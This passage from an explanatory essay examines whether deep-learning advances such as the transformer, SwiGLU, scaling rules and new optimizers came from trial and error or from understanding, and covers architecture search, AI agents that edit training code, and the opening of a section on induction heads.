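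Noam Shazeer, another of the inventors, also started from the hardware. In *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, he explained that a chip multiplying one list of activations by a weight matrix spends 99% of its time fetching the matrix from memory. Processing many examples at once spreads that time across them, but with an LSTM the stored activations then fill the memory and limit the size of the model. A transformer avoids the problem by processing a whole sequence at once. Shazeer said he joined the project after hearing colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention. He said he mostly builds on old ideas and looks for computations that could run more efficiently.

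In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) made three comparisons based on these concerns. Let $n$ be the number of tokens in the text and $d$ the number of activations at each position.

| | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, roughly | $n^2 d$ | $n d^2$ |
| Steps that must run one after another | constant | grows with $n$ |
| Longest path between two positions | constant | grows with $n$ |

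For a sentence of 50 tokens and $d = 512$, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer. The advantage disappears when the text is $d$ tokens long, but the sentences in translation were much shorter.

The transformer drew partly on the mathematics of vanishing gradients. In comparing path lengths, Vaswani and colleagues cited work by Hochreiter and others on why recurrent networks struggle to connect distant events, and argued that shorter paths make such connections easier to learn.

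The $\sqrt{d_h}$ in the attention formula came from a smaller calculation. Earlier researchers had found that attention based on plain products of queries and keys did worse than a rival version when the queries and keys were long. If their entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum of $d_h$ products has variance $d_h$ and a typical size of $\sqrt{d_h}$. With 64 entries, a typical logit is around 8, and $e^8$ is almost 3,000, so the softmax would put nearly all the weight on a few positions and its gradient would be tiny. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ gives the logits a typical size of 1. Vaswani and colleagues said only that they suspected this problem explained the worse results, and the calculation uses idealized random numbers, not the activations of a trained model.

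Translation tests showed that the transformer outperformed earlier systems. On English to German, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, scored 26.36 and used more than three times as much training compute.

Vaswani and colleagues then varied the design to see which parts mattered. On their development set, a model with one attention head scored 24.9, the standard model with eight scored 25.8, and a model with 32 scored 25.4. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than removing seven of the eight heads did. Replacing the fixed codes for word positions with learned ones made almost no difference, and they kept the fixed codes because these might work on longer texts than any in the training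 data. Llion Jones, a co-author, said at an NVIDIA conference that the team had begun removing pieces of the model to see how much worse it would get, and that it started getting better. The paper's title came from the realization that attention was the most important part.

Vaswani and colleagues did look inside their trained models, and an appendix to "Attention Is All You Need" shows attention weights for example sentences. In one, several heads link "making" to the distant words "more difficult", and in another, two heads seem to link "its" to what it refers to. They described easier interpretation as a possible "side benefit" of attention, and did not tie any design choice to these observations.

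Their arguments explain why a transformer trains quickly and can connect distant words, but not why its advantage over the LSTM should grow with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues later found it does. The inventors seem to have had good reason to expect a faster network, but not the growing advantage. Uszkoreit rejects the idea that the transformer came from a single insight. He said the project also needed earlier work on attention, better optimizers and a library of fast, carefully written code, and that hardly anyone is an expert in all of these.

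### Gated layers

Between its attention steps, a transformer has a feed-forward layer that processes each position separately. In its original form, the layer multiplies the activations $x$ by a weight matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a gate:

$$\text{output} = \big(\phi(xW) \odot xV\big)\,W_2 .$$

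Here $\phi$ is a simple function applied to each number, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so that one list controls how much of the other gets through. Gates of this kind already existed. Shazeer put five versions into the transformer, each with a different $\phi$, and trained each to fill in missing stretches of text. Because a gated layer has three matrices instead of two, he reduced its inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same.

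All five gated versions reached a lower loss than the ungated baseline's 1.677. The best two, GEGLU and SwiGLU, reached 1.633 and 1.636. Repeated shorter runs of the same design typically differed by 0.01 or less, so the improvement was much larger than the variation between runs. The gated versions also mostly did better on language tasks afterwards, though those results were noisier. A version with no $\phi$, which merely multiplies two lists of numbers, reached 1.648 and beat the original gate, whose values always lie between 0 and 1. This counts against the idea that the gate works by opening and closing.

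Shazeer had no explanation for any of this, and ended the paper with "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". This is the purest example of trial and error among the major changes, though other cases may be harder to recognize because the researchers were less candid. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) confirmed the gain in a new test, and SwiGLU became the usual choice in open language models.

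A detailed explanation came six years after Shazeer's paper. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, studied two-layer networks using the neural tangent kernel. For two training examples $x_i$ and $x_j$, the kernel is

$$K_{ij} = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i),\ \nabla_\theta f(x_j) \big\rangle ,$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $\theta$ stands for all its weights. The kernel measures how far a training step on one example also changes the output for the other. If the off-diagonal entries are large, examples interfere with one another. Lyu and colleagues found that adding a gate changes the kernel to approximately

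$$\tilde K_{ij} \approx K_{ij}\,\frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{d} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each input. For long random inputs, the extra factor is close to 1 when $i = j$ and close to 0 otherwise. The gate therefore leaves each example's effect on itself roughly unchanged and weakens its effect on the rest.

The speed of training depends on the kernel's condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The loss after $t$ steps is at most $(1 - 1/\kappa)^t$ times the starting loss. This guarantees a hundredfold reduction after about 460 steps when $\kappa = 100$ and after about 44 steps when $\kappa = 10$. Lyu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, gating makes the condition number much smaller. Their experiments, which included GPT-2, suggest that gated models fit the training data faster but have about the same gap between training and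 test loss.

The proof assumes random inputs and a very wide network whose weights hardly change during training. Real language models have many layers and their weights change a good deal, so this may be only part of the reason. The explanation also came from theory, not from decoding a trained model, and gated layers had been in wide use for years by then.

### The rules for dividing compute

Kaplan and colleagues, and later Hoffmann and colleagues with the Chinchilla rule, found their rules by fitting curves to the losses of training runs. The fits need only each run's number of weights, number of tokens and final loss.

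Gundlach and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Porian and colleagues and one by Pearce and Song, that found several reasons why the first curve was misleading. Kaplan and colleagues had used small models, and their count of each model's weights left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. With 50,000 possible tokens and lists of 256 numbers, this table holds 12.8 million weights, while four transformer layers of that width hold only about 3 million. In a model with 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, the table makes up less than 1% of the total. Leaving it out therefore distorts the count for small models but hardly changes it for large ones, which tilts any curve fitted to the small models.

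The length of the warmup was another cause. Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup length for every run, so warmup took up a larger share of the short runs than of the long ones.

These were measurement errors, and researchers found them through careful experiments. Inspecting a trained model's activations would not have helped. The mistake was hard to notice because the two rules nearly agree at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues worked. The damage is also hard to estimate, because outsiders don't know which rule the developers of many models of the period followed.

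Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula and used it to predict the best setting at a scale where a search would have taken too much compute, so "trial and error" does not describe their work well. Neither does "high-level insight", because nobody had derived the formula from a theory of how networks learn. The formula is most like an empirical law such as Hooke's law for springs, which engineers could use long before anyone understood the forces between atoms.

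### Filtered text and checkable answers

The newest text collection in the 2026 experiment on open training recipes had been filtered with a classifier, a small model that scores web pages for quality. Developers keep only the pages with high scores. They can compare filters by training a model on each filtered collection and testing it on benchmarks. They can do all of this without examining the trained models' internals.

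Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also doesn't require studying the network's internals. The best-known openly published example is DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer chooses the problems and the scoring rule, and a program checks the answers the model produces. This in effect moves trial and error into the training run, and the developer doesn't have to know what a good chain of reasoning looks like.

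However, the form of a method doesn't show how its inventors found it. Someone could study a model's internals, notice that it already holds knowledge it rarely uses, and design a reward to bring that knowledge out. That reward would look the same as one designed without studying the model's internals. We can only say that these two changes *could* have been found without studying trained networks.

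### What theory has contributed

The clearest success for theory is hyperparameter transfer, which Yang and colleagues did in 2022 using the µParam rules. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Developers usually find good values by trying many, but a company that can afford to train its largest model only once has to search on a small model and transfer the values.

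A single unit in a wide layer shows why a rule is needed. The unit adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Starting weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore keep the output at about the same size whatever the width. Training updates don't cancel in this way, because the gradient picks the direction of every update so that they push the output together. With the common Adam optimizer, one step moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, and so the output changes by about

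$$n \times \eta .$$

If the width grows from 256 to 4,096 and the learning rate $\eta$ stays the same, each step changes the output 16 times as much, so a rate that worked for the small model may ruin the large one's training. Dividing $\eta$ by 16 returns the change to its original size. The full rule treats the first and last layers differently, but the reasoning is similar.

Somebody worked out this advance on paper. It concerns the typical size of activations in any network of a given shape, and it requires no knowledge of what a particular model has learned. Wortsman and colleagues' test suggests that it saves work in the search for good settings but doesn't lower the loss. Estimates of compute-equivalent gains usually leave out this saving because they compare only the final runs.

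Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, which would predict broad quantities such as the loss, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas. Their evidence includes exact solutions for some simplified networks and the simpler mathematics that very wide networks follow. They also cite regularities such as scaling laws, and behaviour that recurs in very different networks. The practical results they list so far are scaling laws that guide the use of compute, hyperparameter transfer, some new optimizers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

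Simon and colleagues nevertheless concede most of what Hobbhahn and Chan claimed, writing that developers still train networks with methods "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles" and that theory plays little part in daily practice. The concession is more believable because theorists would presumably like to claim more credit. But they are also arguing for more theory, and the field's reliance on guesswork helps their case.

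They compare deep learning to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, and to the aeroplane, which people built partly by trial and error before there was a mature theory of flight. In both cases, theory then led to better machines. If deep learning follows the same course, the record so far would be weak evidence of where later advances will come from. They expect interpretability and theory to develop together, with interpretability as a kind of biology of trained networks and theory as a physics of training.

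### What the papers leave out

All these histories rely heavily on papers, which are poor records of how people think. The transformer paper justifies its design with a tidy comparison of three quantities. It doesn't mention the networks that ignored word order and still beat LSTMs on search data, although by Uszkoreit's account they convinced his group to give up recurrence. His announcement at the time, Uszkoreit (2017), *Transformer*, presented self-attention as particularly well suited to understanding language. These accounts are compatible, but a historian who had only the paper would have missed where the work began.

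Papers also leave out most of the trial and error. The transformer paper lists about 20 configurations, but a footnote credits one author, Niki Parmar, with designing and testing "countless model variants". The paper does not describe the other variants or what the team learned from them.

The same tidying could hide contributions from interpretability. Suppose the transformer team had looked at its attention maps, noticed that one head was doing two jobs and decided to add more heads. The finished paper might still have justified the extra heads with a general argument and a table of scores. So when a paper doesn't mention studying a trained network, that is only weak evidence that nobody did. Recollections fill some of the gaps, but they come from people describing a famous success several years later, who also tend to tidy the story.

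Recent work often has no paper because leading laboratories now publish little about how they build their best models. Even the evidence that gated layers became standard comes from open models. The record is best for 2015 to 2022, when interpretability was a small field with few tools. The table below covers the documented part of the history.

| Change | Starting point | Deciding evidence | Use of a network's internals | Explanation |
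|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections, 2015 | Deeper networks had higher training error | Error rates with and without shortcuts | Gradient and response sizes, as checks | Partial; He and colleagues left the cause open |
| Batch normalization, 2015 | An idea about shifting inputs to layers | Deep networks began to converge | The idea concerned activations in general | Given at once, disputed in 2018 |
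| Transformer, 2017 | LSTMs trained too slowly to use all the data | Translation scores and ablations | Attention maps, as a side benefit | Speed and short paths, given at once |
| Gated layers, 2020 | Existing gate designs | Loss at equal size and compute | None reported | 2026, for a simplified network |
| Chinchilla rule, 2022 | A 2020 rule fitted to small models | Curves fitted to losses | None needed | Causes of the earlier error traced by 2024 |
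| Hyperparameter transfer, 2022 | Large models cost too much to tune | Best settings carried over between sizes | Typical activation sizes, by calculation | Came first and produced the method |
| Classifier-filtered text | Web text of uneven quality | Benchmark scores | None needed | Incomplete; the benefit may change with scale |
| Learning from checkable answers | Problems that a program can mark | Scores on such problems | None needed | Incomplete; no measurements across scales |

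## Experiments that test many changes at once

Histories of famous changes leave out the many proposals that failed. To find out how often a promising change helps, a research team can build dozens of published proposals into one program, train a model with each under the same conditions and compare the results. In other experiments, a program proposes the changes, which tests how much trial and error can achieve when nobody knows why a change works.

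### Retests of published improvements

By 2017, researchers had reported better results than the LSTM's with a series of new recurrent networks. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) retested two of these networks. One was the recurrent highway network, which can update its hidden state several times per token. The other used a cell found by an automated search at Google. (A cell is the unit that a recurrent network applies at every token.) An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, the amount of dropout and a few other settings for both designs and for an ordinary LSTM. The score was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The table gives results for models with 24 to 28 million weights on two small text collections.

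| Design | Penn Treebank, as published before | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Cell found by search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last to first, ahead of both newer designs. Its improvement came partly from careful choices about standard components, such as where to apply dropout, and partly from better settings. Repeated runs suggested that a difference of 1.0 was reliable, so luck probably doesn't explain the new order. On a third collection, which tests prediction of single characters, the larger models almost tied, though the researchers trained them for only about a tenth as long as an earlier group had. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported slightly better scores with a plain LSTM, 57.3 and 65.8 on the first two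 collections. Melis and colleagues concluded that the cells have similar capacity and differ mainly in how easy they are to train and to keep from overfitting.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* reported a much larger test of the transformer in 2021. Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google trained 51 variants of a transformer with 223 million weights, keeping either the number of weights or the amount of computation close to the baseline's where they could. Fifteen variants reached a lower final loss than the baseline's 1.838, but only eight beat it by more than 0.02. Five of the eight use gated layers, including SwiGLU, and the other three give the model many more weights but use only some of them for each token.

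Several of the changes that helped had first appeared in the codebase the team used for the retest. A gain may therefore depend on details of the code in which its inventors measured it. The team also wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check its own versions for mistakes. Six replied, and all six confirmed the code was correct.

Narang's team deliberately didn't tune each variant, which probably favoured the baseline. To check how much this mattered, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Two improved on the first attempt, and the best lowered the loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. They argue that a useful improvement should work without special settings. That standard is reasonable for a developer choosing a method, but it means that a change counts as a failure even if it only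 needs a different learning rate.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 mostly newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion weights, again without tuning each one. Their baseline already had gated layers and other proven components, so a new change had to add to their gains. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and the baseline scored 48.3%. Three baseline runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that.

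Some of those six could be luck. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\% .$$

Zhao and colleagues therefore also applied a stricter threshold, 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Two changes passed: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which moves the normalization step in half of the layers. When they trained a model with HybridNorm and 3 billion weights, training failed with all three random seeds. Softpick was therefore the only one of the 19 changes to pass both tests.

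Even that result is uncertain, because three runs give a poor estimate of how much scores vary by chance. When Zhao and colleagues compared three runs of Softpick with three of the baseline, they got a p-value of 0.0053, which is too high for the stricter threshold. But a strict threshold also rejects real gains. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. One of them, a form of the query-key normalization that Dehghani and colleagues used, gained 0.5 points in the smaller model and 1.4 in the larger one. However, all the larger-model comparisons use the same single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, every change would look better than it is.

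The same changes helped at both sizes, but their ranking differed. The best of the seven at 1.2 billion weights came sixth at 3 billion, and the sixth became the best. The new best combined query-key normalization with GeGLU, although GeGLU alone had made almost no difference in the smaller model. This may be because components interact, as Gundlach and colleagues' ablations also suggested, but most models were trained only once, so the change in ranking could be noise. Trials on a smaller model can apparently screen out harmful changes but can't be relied on to pick the best one.

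The score used to judge changes matters too. Replacing the softmax with a simpler function that treats each position separately raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut benchmark accuracy by 16 points. A search keeping every change that barely affected the loss would have kept this one.

Trial and error can be a good source of progress even when few changes survive retesting. One success like SwiGLU can justify dozens of failures, because every later developer can use it. These retests cover published proposals, whose inventors had already reported good results. Companies try many changes they never publish, and the success rate of those changes may be quite different.

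### Optimizers and badly tuned baselines

Most developers of language models use the AdamW optimizer, even though published papers claim that other optimizers train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten alternatives with AdamW after tuning them all in the same way. They measured speed by how much text each optimizer needed to reach a given loss.

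Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from tuning AdamW badly. Several papers had taken its settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million weights, tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains.

Settings matter this much because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the loss $L$ is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, a small change in loss corresponds to a much larger change in compute:

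$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{|\Delta L|}{L} .$$

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates as low as 0.05 for $\alpha$, the exponent relating loss to compute. At that value, a 2% difference in loss is equivalent to a 40% difference in compute, so a mediocre learning rate can hide an improvement as large as those that papers report, or create the appearance of one.

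Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time until no change noticeably lowered the loss. In one example, a longer warmup and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. By the formula above, that is worth about a fifth of the compute. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, because Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) of about 0.6, while AdamW's best value was about 0.1.

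In the tuned comparison, the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4-fold. Four of the ten alternatives, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million weights. Three others gave smaller speedups, and the last three, two of which mainly save memory, were about as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion weights, the best optimizers were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and their benchmark scores were no better.

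Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) had already suggested in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that the range of settings researchers search may be the most important factor in how optimizers rank. They could reverse published results by changing that range. They also pointed out that, with enough tuning, an optimizer that can imitate a simpler one should never do worse, because the tuner can always choose the settings that imitate it.

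Muon, one of the four successful matrix methods, didn't come from blind guessing. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix $G$, which mathematicians can write as

$$G = U \Sigma V^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the gradient in each of several independent directions. Muon approximately replaces $G$ with $UV^{\top}$, so the training step is equally strong in every direction. Bernstein and Newhouse had shown that an older optimizer, Shampoo, reduces to this formula once its running averages are removed. Muon's inventors built on that result, so theory contributed to the method even though experiments decided whether it was worth using.

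Theory also matters to the dispute about larger models. Shikai Qiu and colleagues found that Muon and two related optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4-fold in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. They attribute the difference between studies mostly to how researchers chose settings for the larger models, where a full search takes too much compute.

Yang and colleagues' rule for Adam divides the learning rate by 16 when a layer becomes 16 times as wide. Qiu and colleagues derived a different rule for Muon, in which the learning rate is proportional to

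$$\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. If both grow 16-fold, the learning rate should stay the same. The reason is that $UV^{\top}$ never lengthens the list of activations it multiplies, whatever the width. Someone who applied Adam's rule to Muon would make its steps 16 times too small. With standard settings that ignored the new rules, the advantage of all three optimizers quickly disappeared as the models grew.

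This doesn't quite settle the matter. Wen and colleagues did account for scale, by fitting curves to the best settings of small models and using them to predict settings for the larger ones. But they tested the prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW. If the predicted settings were worse for Muon, the study underestimated its advantage. The two groups also used different text, and the 1.1-fold result comes from models trained on eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers have already used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights.

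### Searching for designs automatically

Automated search repeatedly proposes a design, trains it, scores it, and uses the score to decide what to keep or propose next. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has described architecture search as a rival to understanding, since it could improve networks without anyone learning how they work.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small recurrent network, the controller, to design image-recognition networks. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters that scan the image, with four options for each. It also chose which earlier layers to connect. Even without counting the choice of connections, a 15-layer network had $64^{15}$ possible designs, about $10^{27}$, and the search trained 12,800 networks.

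After each batch of $m$ networks, the program adjusted the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k - b) .$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the choices that describe one network, $R_k$ is that network's score on images held back from training, and $b$ is a running average of recent scores. If a network scored above $b$, the update made its choices more likely. The update used only the network's score, without information about its activations or mistakes.

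The search's best design misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A similar human design misclassified 3.74%, but another human design in the same comparison reached 3.46%. People had also left the search much less to discover. They let the controller choose shortcuts between layers and built batch normalization into the candidates, two ideas that human researchers had recently established. They also took the training settings from a published human design and tuned the best design afterwards.

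Zoph and Le used the same method to search for a recurrent cell, which reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, 3.6 better than the previous best. When Melis and colleagues retested this cell with equal tuning, its perplexity was 1.4 points worse than the LSTM's on Penn Treebank, which the search had used to select it, and 3.9 points worse on Wikitext-2. They suggested that the design might have overfitted to Penn Treebank, though they had tested it only in a single-layer form and only on those two datasets.

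The limits of the search space mattered more in the long run. The controller could only choose how to combine the current token with the state left by the previous one, so every design it could produce was recurrent. Running the search longer could not have produced the transformer, which dropped that running state a year later and made the whole family of cells largely obsolete.

A good result from a search doesn't prove that the search procedure is good, because random choices from the same space may do as well. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared random search with ENAS, a leading method that saves time by letting candidate networks share weights. Random search that abandoned poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. Random search with shared weights did better still and set a new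 record among search methods on Penn Treebank.

Because random choices do as well, it is hard to credit the learned search. Much of the success must come from the people who filled the search space with good designs and from the ability to train many of them. The comparison covers only one method and two small tasks, so a learned search might still beat random search on harder ones. Li and Talwalkar also found that many published results in the field were difficult to reproduce, so its reported successes are less certain.

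Searches for better transformers have had mixed results in retests. The Evolved Transformer came from a program that repeatedly altered the original transformer and kept the best versions. In the 2021 comparison, its loss was slightly worse than the baseline's (1.863 against 1.838), although it used about a tenth less computation. A search for efficient language models by So and colleagues produced Primer, which squares the output of the simple nonlinear step inside each feed-forward layer. Zhao and colleagues retested only the squaring. It improved accuracy by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion weights, which was not significant under their stricter threshold, and by 0.9 points at 3 billion.

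### Agents that edit training code

Newer searches use language models to propose the changes. An AI agent can edit ordinary code, so people no longer need to list every option in advance. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, released a small example called autoresearch. It starts from a version of nanochat, his inexpensive GPT-2 replacement, that he cut down to about 630 lines of code.

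According to the blog Garry's List, a person writes a plain-text file of instructions on how to do research. The agent then edits the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, checks the score and keeps or discards the edit. It runs around twelve experiments an hour, so it can complete about a hundred overnight on one graphics chip.

The five-minute limit makes runs comparable even when the agent changes the size of the model, but it also makes the agent look for whatever works best in five minutes on that particular chip. An improvement that helps only in long runs would look useless. If two changes help only in combination, an agent that tries them separately will discard both. Useless edits can also build up by chance. If a harmless but useless edit looked like an improvement one time in twenty, an agent that tried a hundred such edits would keep about five.

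Karpathy plans to have many agents explore different paths in parallel, which might reduce the second problem. Fortune (2026) quotes his wider claim that a swarm of agents can work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a substitute that takes less computation, such as training a smaller network. Smaller networks are not always reliable substitutes. Zhao and colleagues could not use results at 1.2 billion weights to predict which change would be best at 3 billion, and Qiu and colleagues needed new theory to carry optimizer settings from small models to larger ones.

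Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a more dramatic result on a narrower task. Anthropic gives each new version of Claude, its language model, code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

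Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how slow the starting code is and are not speedups of real training. The comparison between models and people is more informative, but Anthropic is measuring its own product. Code that does the same calculation faster is an engineering advance, not a better learning method. So the task gives strong evidence that agents can search well when people specify the goal exactly, but little evidence that they can discover an advance as important as the transformer.

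Another Anthropic experiment gave agents more freedom. They studied whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one during training. The strong model's score was expected to fall between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model would get if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours of work and about $18,000 of compute, though the method didn't transfer cleanly to the company's full-scale models. People gave each of these searches a different amount of help.

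| Search | What the program could change | Score set by people | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, image networks | Filters and connections from a fixed menu | Accuracy on held-back images | Standard layers and training settings |
| Zoph and Le, language | How a recurrent cell combines its inputs | Perplexity on held-back text | The general form of a recurrent cell |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | The training code | Result after five minutes | A small working version of nanochat |
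| Anthropic, faster code | The training code, subject to correctness checks | Running time | Working code for a small model |
| Anthropic, supervision | The hypotheses and experiments | Share of the gap closed | A chosen research problem |

The early programs could only fill in blanks, while the supervision agents designed every experiment themselves, but in each case people decided what counted as success. That decision is hard, as shown by the change that barely affected the loss but lowered accuracy by 16 points.

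### What a trial costs

Trial and error requires enough compute to run the experiments that fail as well as those that succeed. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that Zoph and Le's search used 800 graphics chips for two weeks, or about 31 years on a single chip. The networks were tiny by current standards. Autoresearch uses far less compute because it tests very small models very briefly. A night of a hundred five-minute runs takes a little over eight hours on one chip.

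Careful tuning can cost more than the search for ideas. Melis and colleagues' tuner needed about 1,500 trials to find good settings for one LSTM. Trying five values for each of the six settings that mattered would have taken $5^6$, or 15,625 trials. (Their paper gives $6^5$, which is nearly 8,000, but that is the count for five settings with six values each.)

Such thorough testing is impractical for modern models. Each of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 1.2 billion weights took about 16 hours on eight chips. Giving each of their 19 changes 1,500 trials would have required 28,500 runs and about 3.6 million chip-hours. By the $6ND$ rule, one run takes about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so all the runs together would take roughly $4.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is more than 300 times what Gundlach and colleagues take as representative of a notable model in 2023. A sensible team would use a better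 tuning strategy, as Wen and colleagues did when they retuned only the sensitive settings at larger sizes, but no strategy makes it possible to test every combination at full scale.

Researchers therefore save money by testing at small scale, but they risk choosing changes whose benefits disappear at larger scale. General theory can reduce that risk. For example, rules for transferring learning rates do so, and they also make comparisons between methods fairer. Understanding is more useful when trials are expensive, because it can help researchers rule out bad ones before running them. By the same logic, Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that interpretability tools might reduce the number of training rounds. The experiments in this section don't measure that saving, because none compares the same search with and without such tools.

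### Whether successful search makes understanding unnecessary

Zoph and Le's controller improved its designs using only their scores, so trial and error can work without an explanation. Explanations may still have helped, because the controller chose among components that people had developed for reasons, some of them correct. A random search of a well-chosen space of designs could also do about as well as a leading learned search method.

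HybridNorm ranked second of the 19 changes in the smaller model, so a search that relied on scores at that size would have kept it, but it failed at 3 billion weights. Xiong and colleagues had shown in 2020 that placing normalization after a layer, as HybridNorm does in its feed-forward layers, can make the size of activations grow with depth. Someone who knew this would have had reason to test a deeper model before adopting the change. Zhao and colleagues blame this growth for the failures, which all came between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The consistent timing makes bad luck an unlikely cause. Their diagnosis is plausible but unproven, because the gradients just before the failures were about the same size as the baseline's.

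The newest agents also do more than try changes and read a final score. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, they proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. In another case, after a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude changed one environment setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would have needed an estimated two to three days. Qiu and Yao used a similar method to isolate the rounding errors in low-precision training, though they traced the cause much further into the network.

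Agents' research judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's own next move 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, when the person's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

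Anthropic uses such results to argue that much of AI research can be automated. It describes most progress as incremental: developers "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again", with rare exceptions such as the transformer. This is close to Hobbhahn and Chan's account, even though Anthropic also does a great deal of interpretability research. Finding out what broke is analysis in the broad sense, and it can prevent many blind trials. But in the cases described here, people and agents worked from scores, crash reports, gradient sizes and general theory, without having to decode what a trained network had learned.

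## Induction heads and the architectures they inspired

The study of induction heads is the usual example of interpretability work that advanced capabilities. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers at Anthropic worked out how these heads work by studying small trained models. By the end of 2022, a group at Stanford had designed a new language-model layer with that finding in mind. Potts counts the result among interpretability's successes. The case is unusually easy to check because the designers stated what they had borrowed and compared their layer with earlier ones.

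### Two heads that copy a pattern

After the text "Marie Curie won. Marie", the natural guess for the next word is "Curie". Two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction together. For simplicity, this example counts each word as one token and ignores the full stop.

The first is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The activations at "Curie" then encode both "Curie" and the fact that "Marie" came before it. The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At the final "Marie", its query matches the key of any position whose *preceding* token was "Marie", so the softmax puts most of the weight on "Curie". The head then copies the value from that position, which makes "Curie" a more likely next token.

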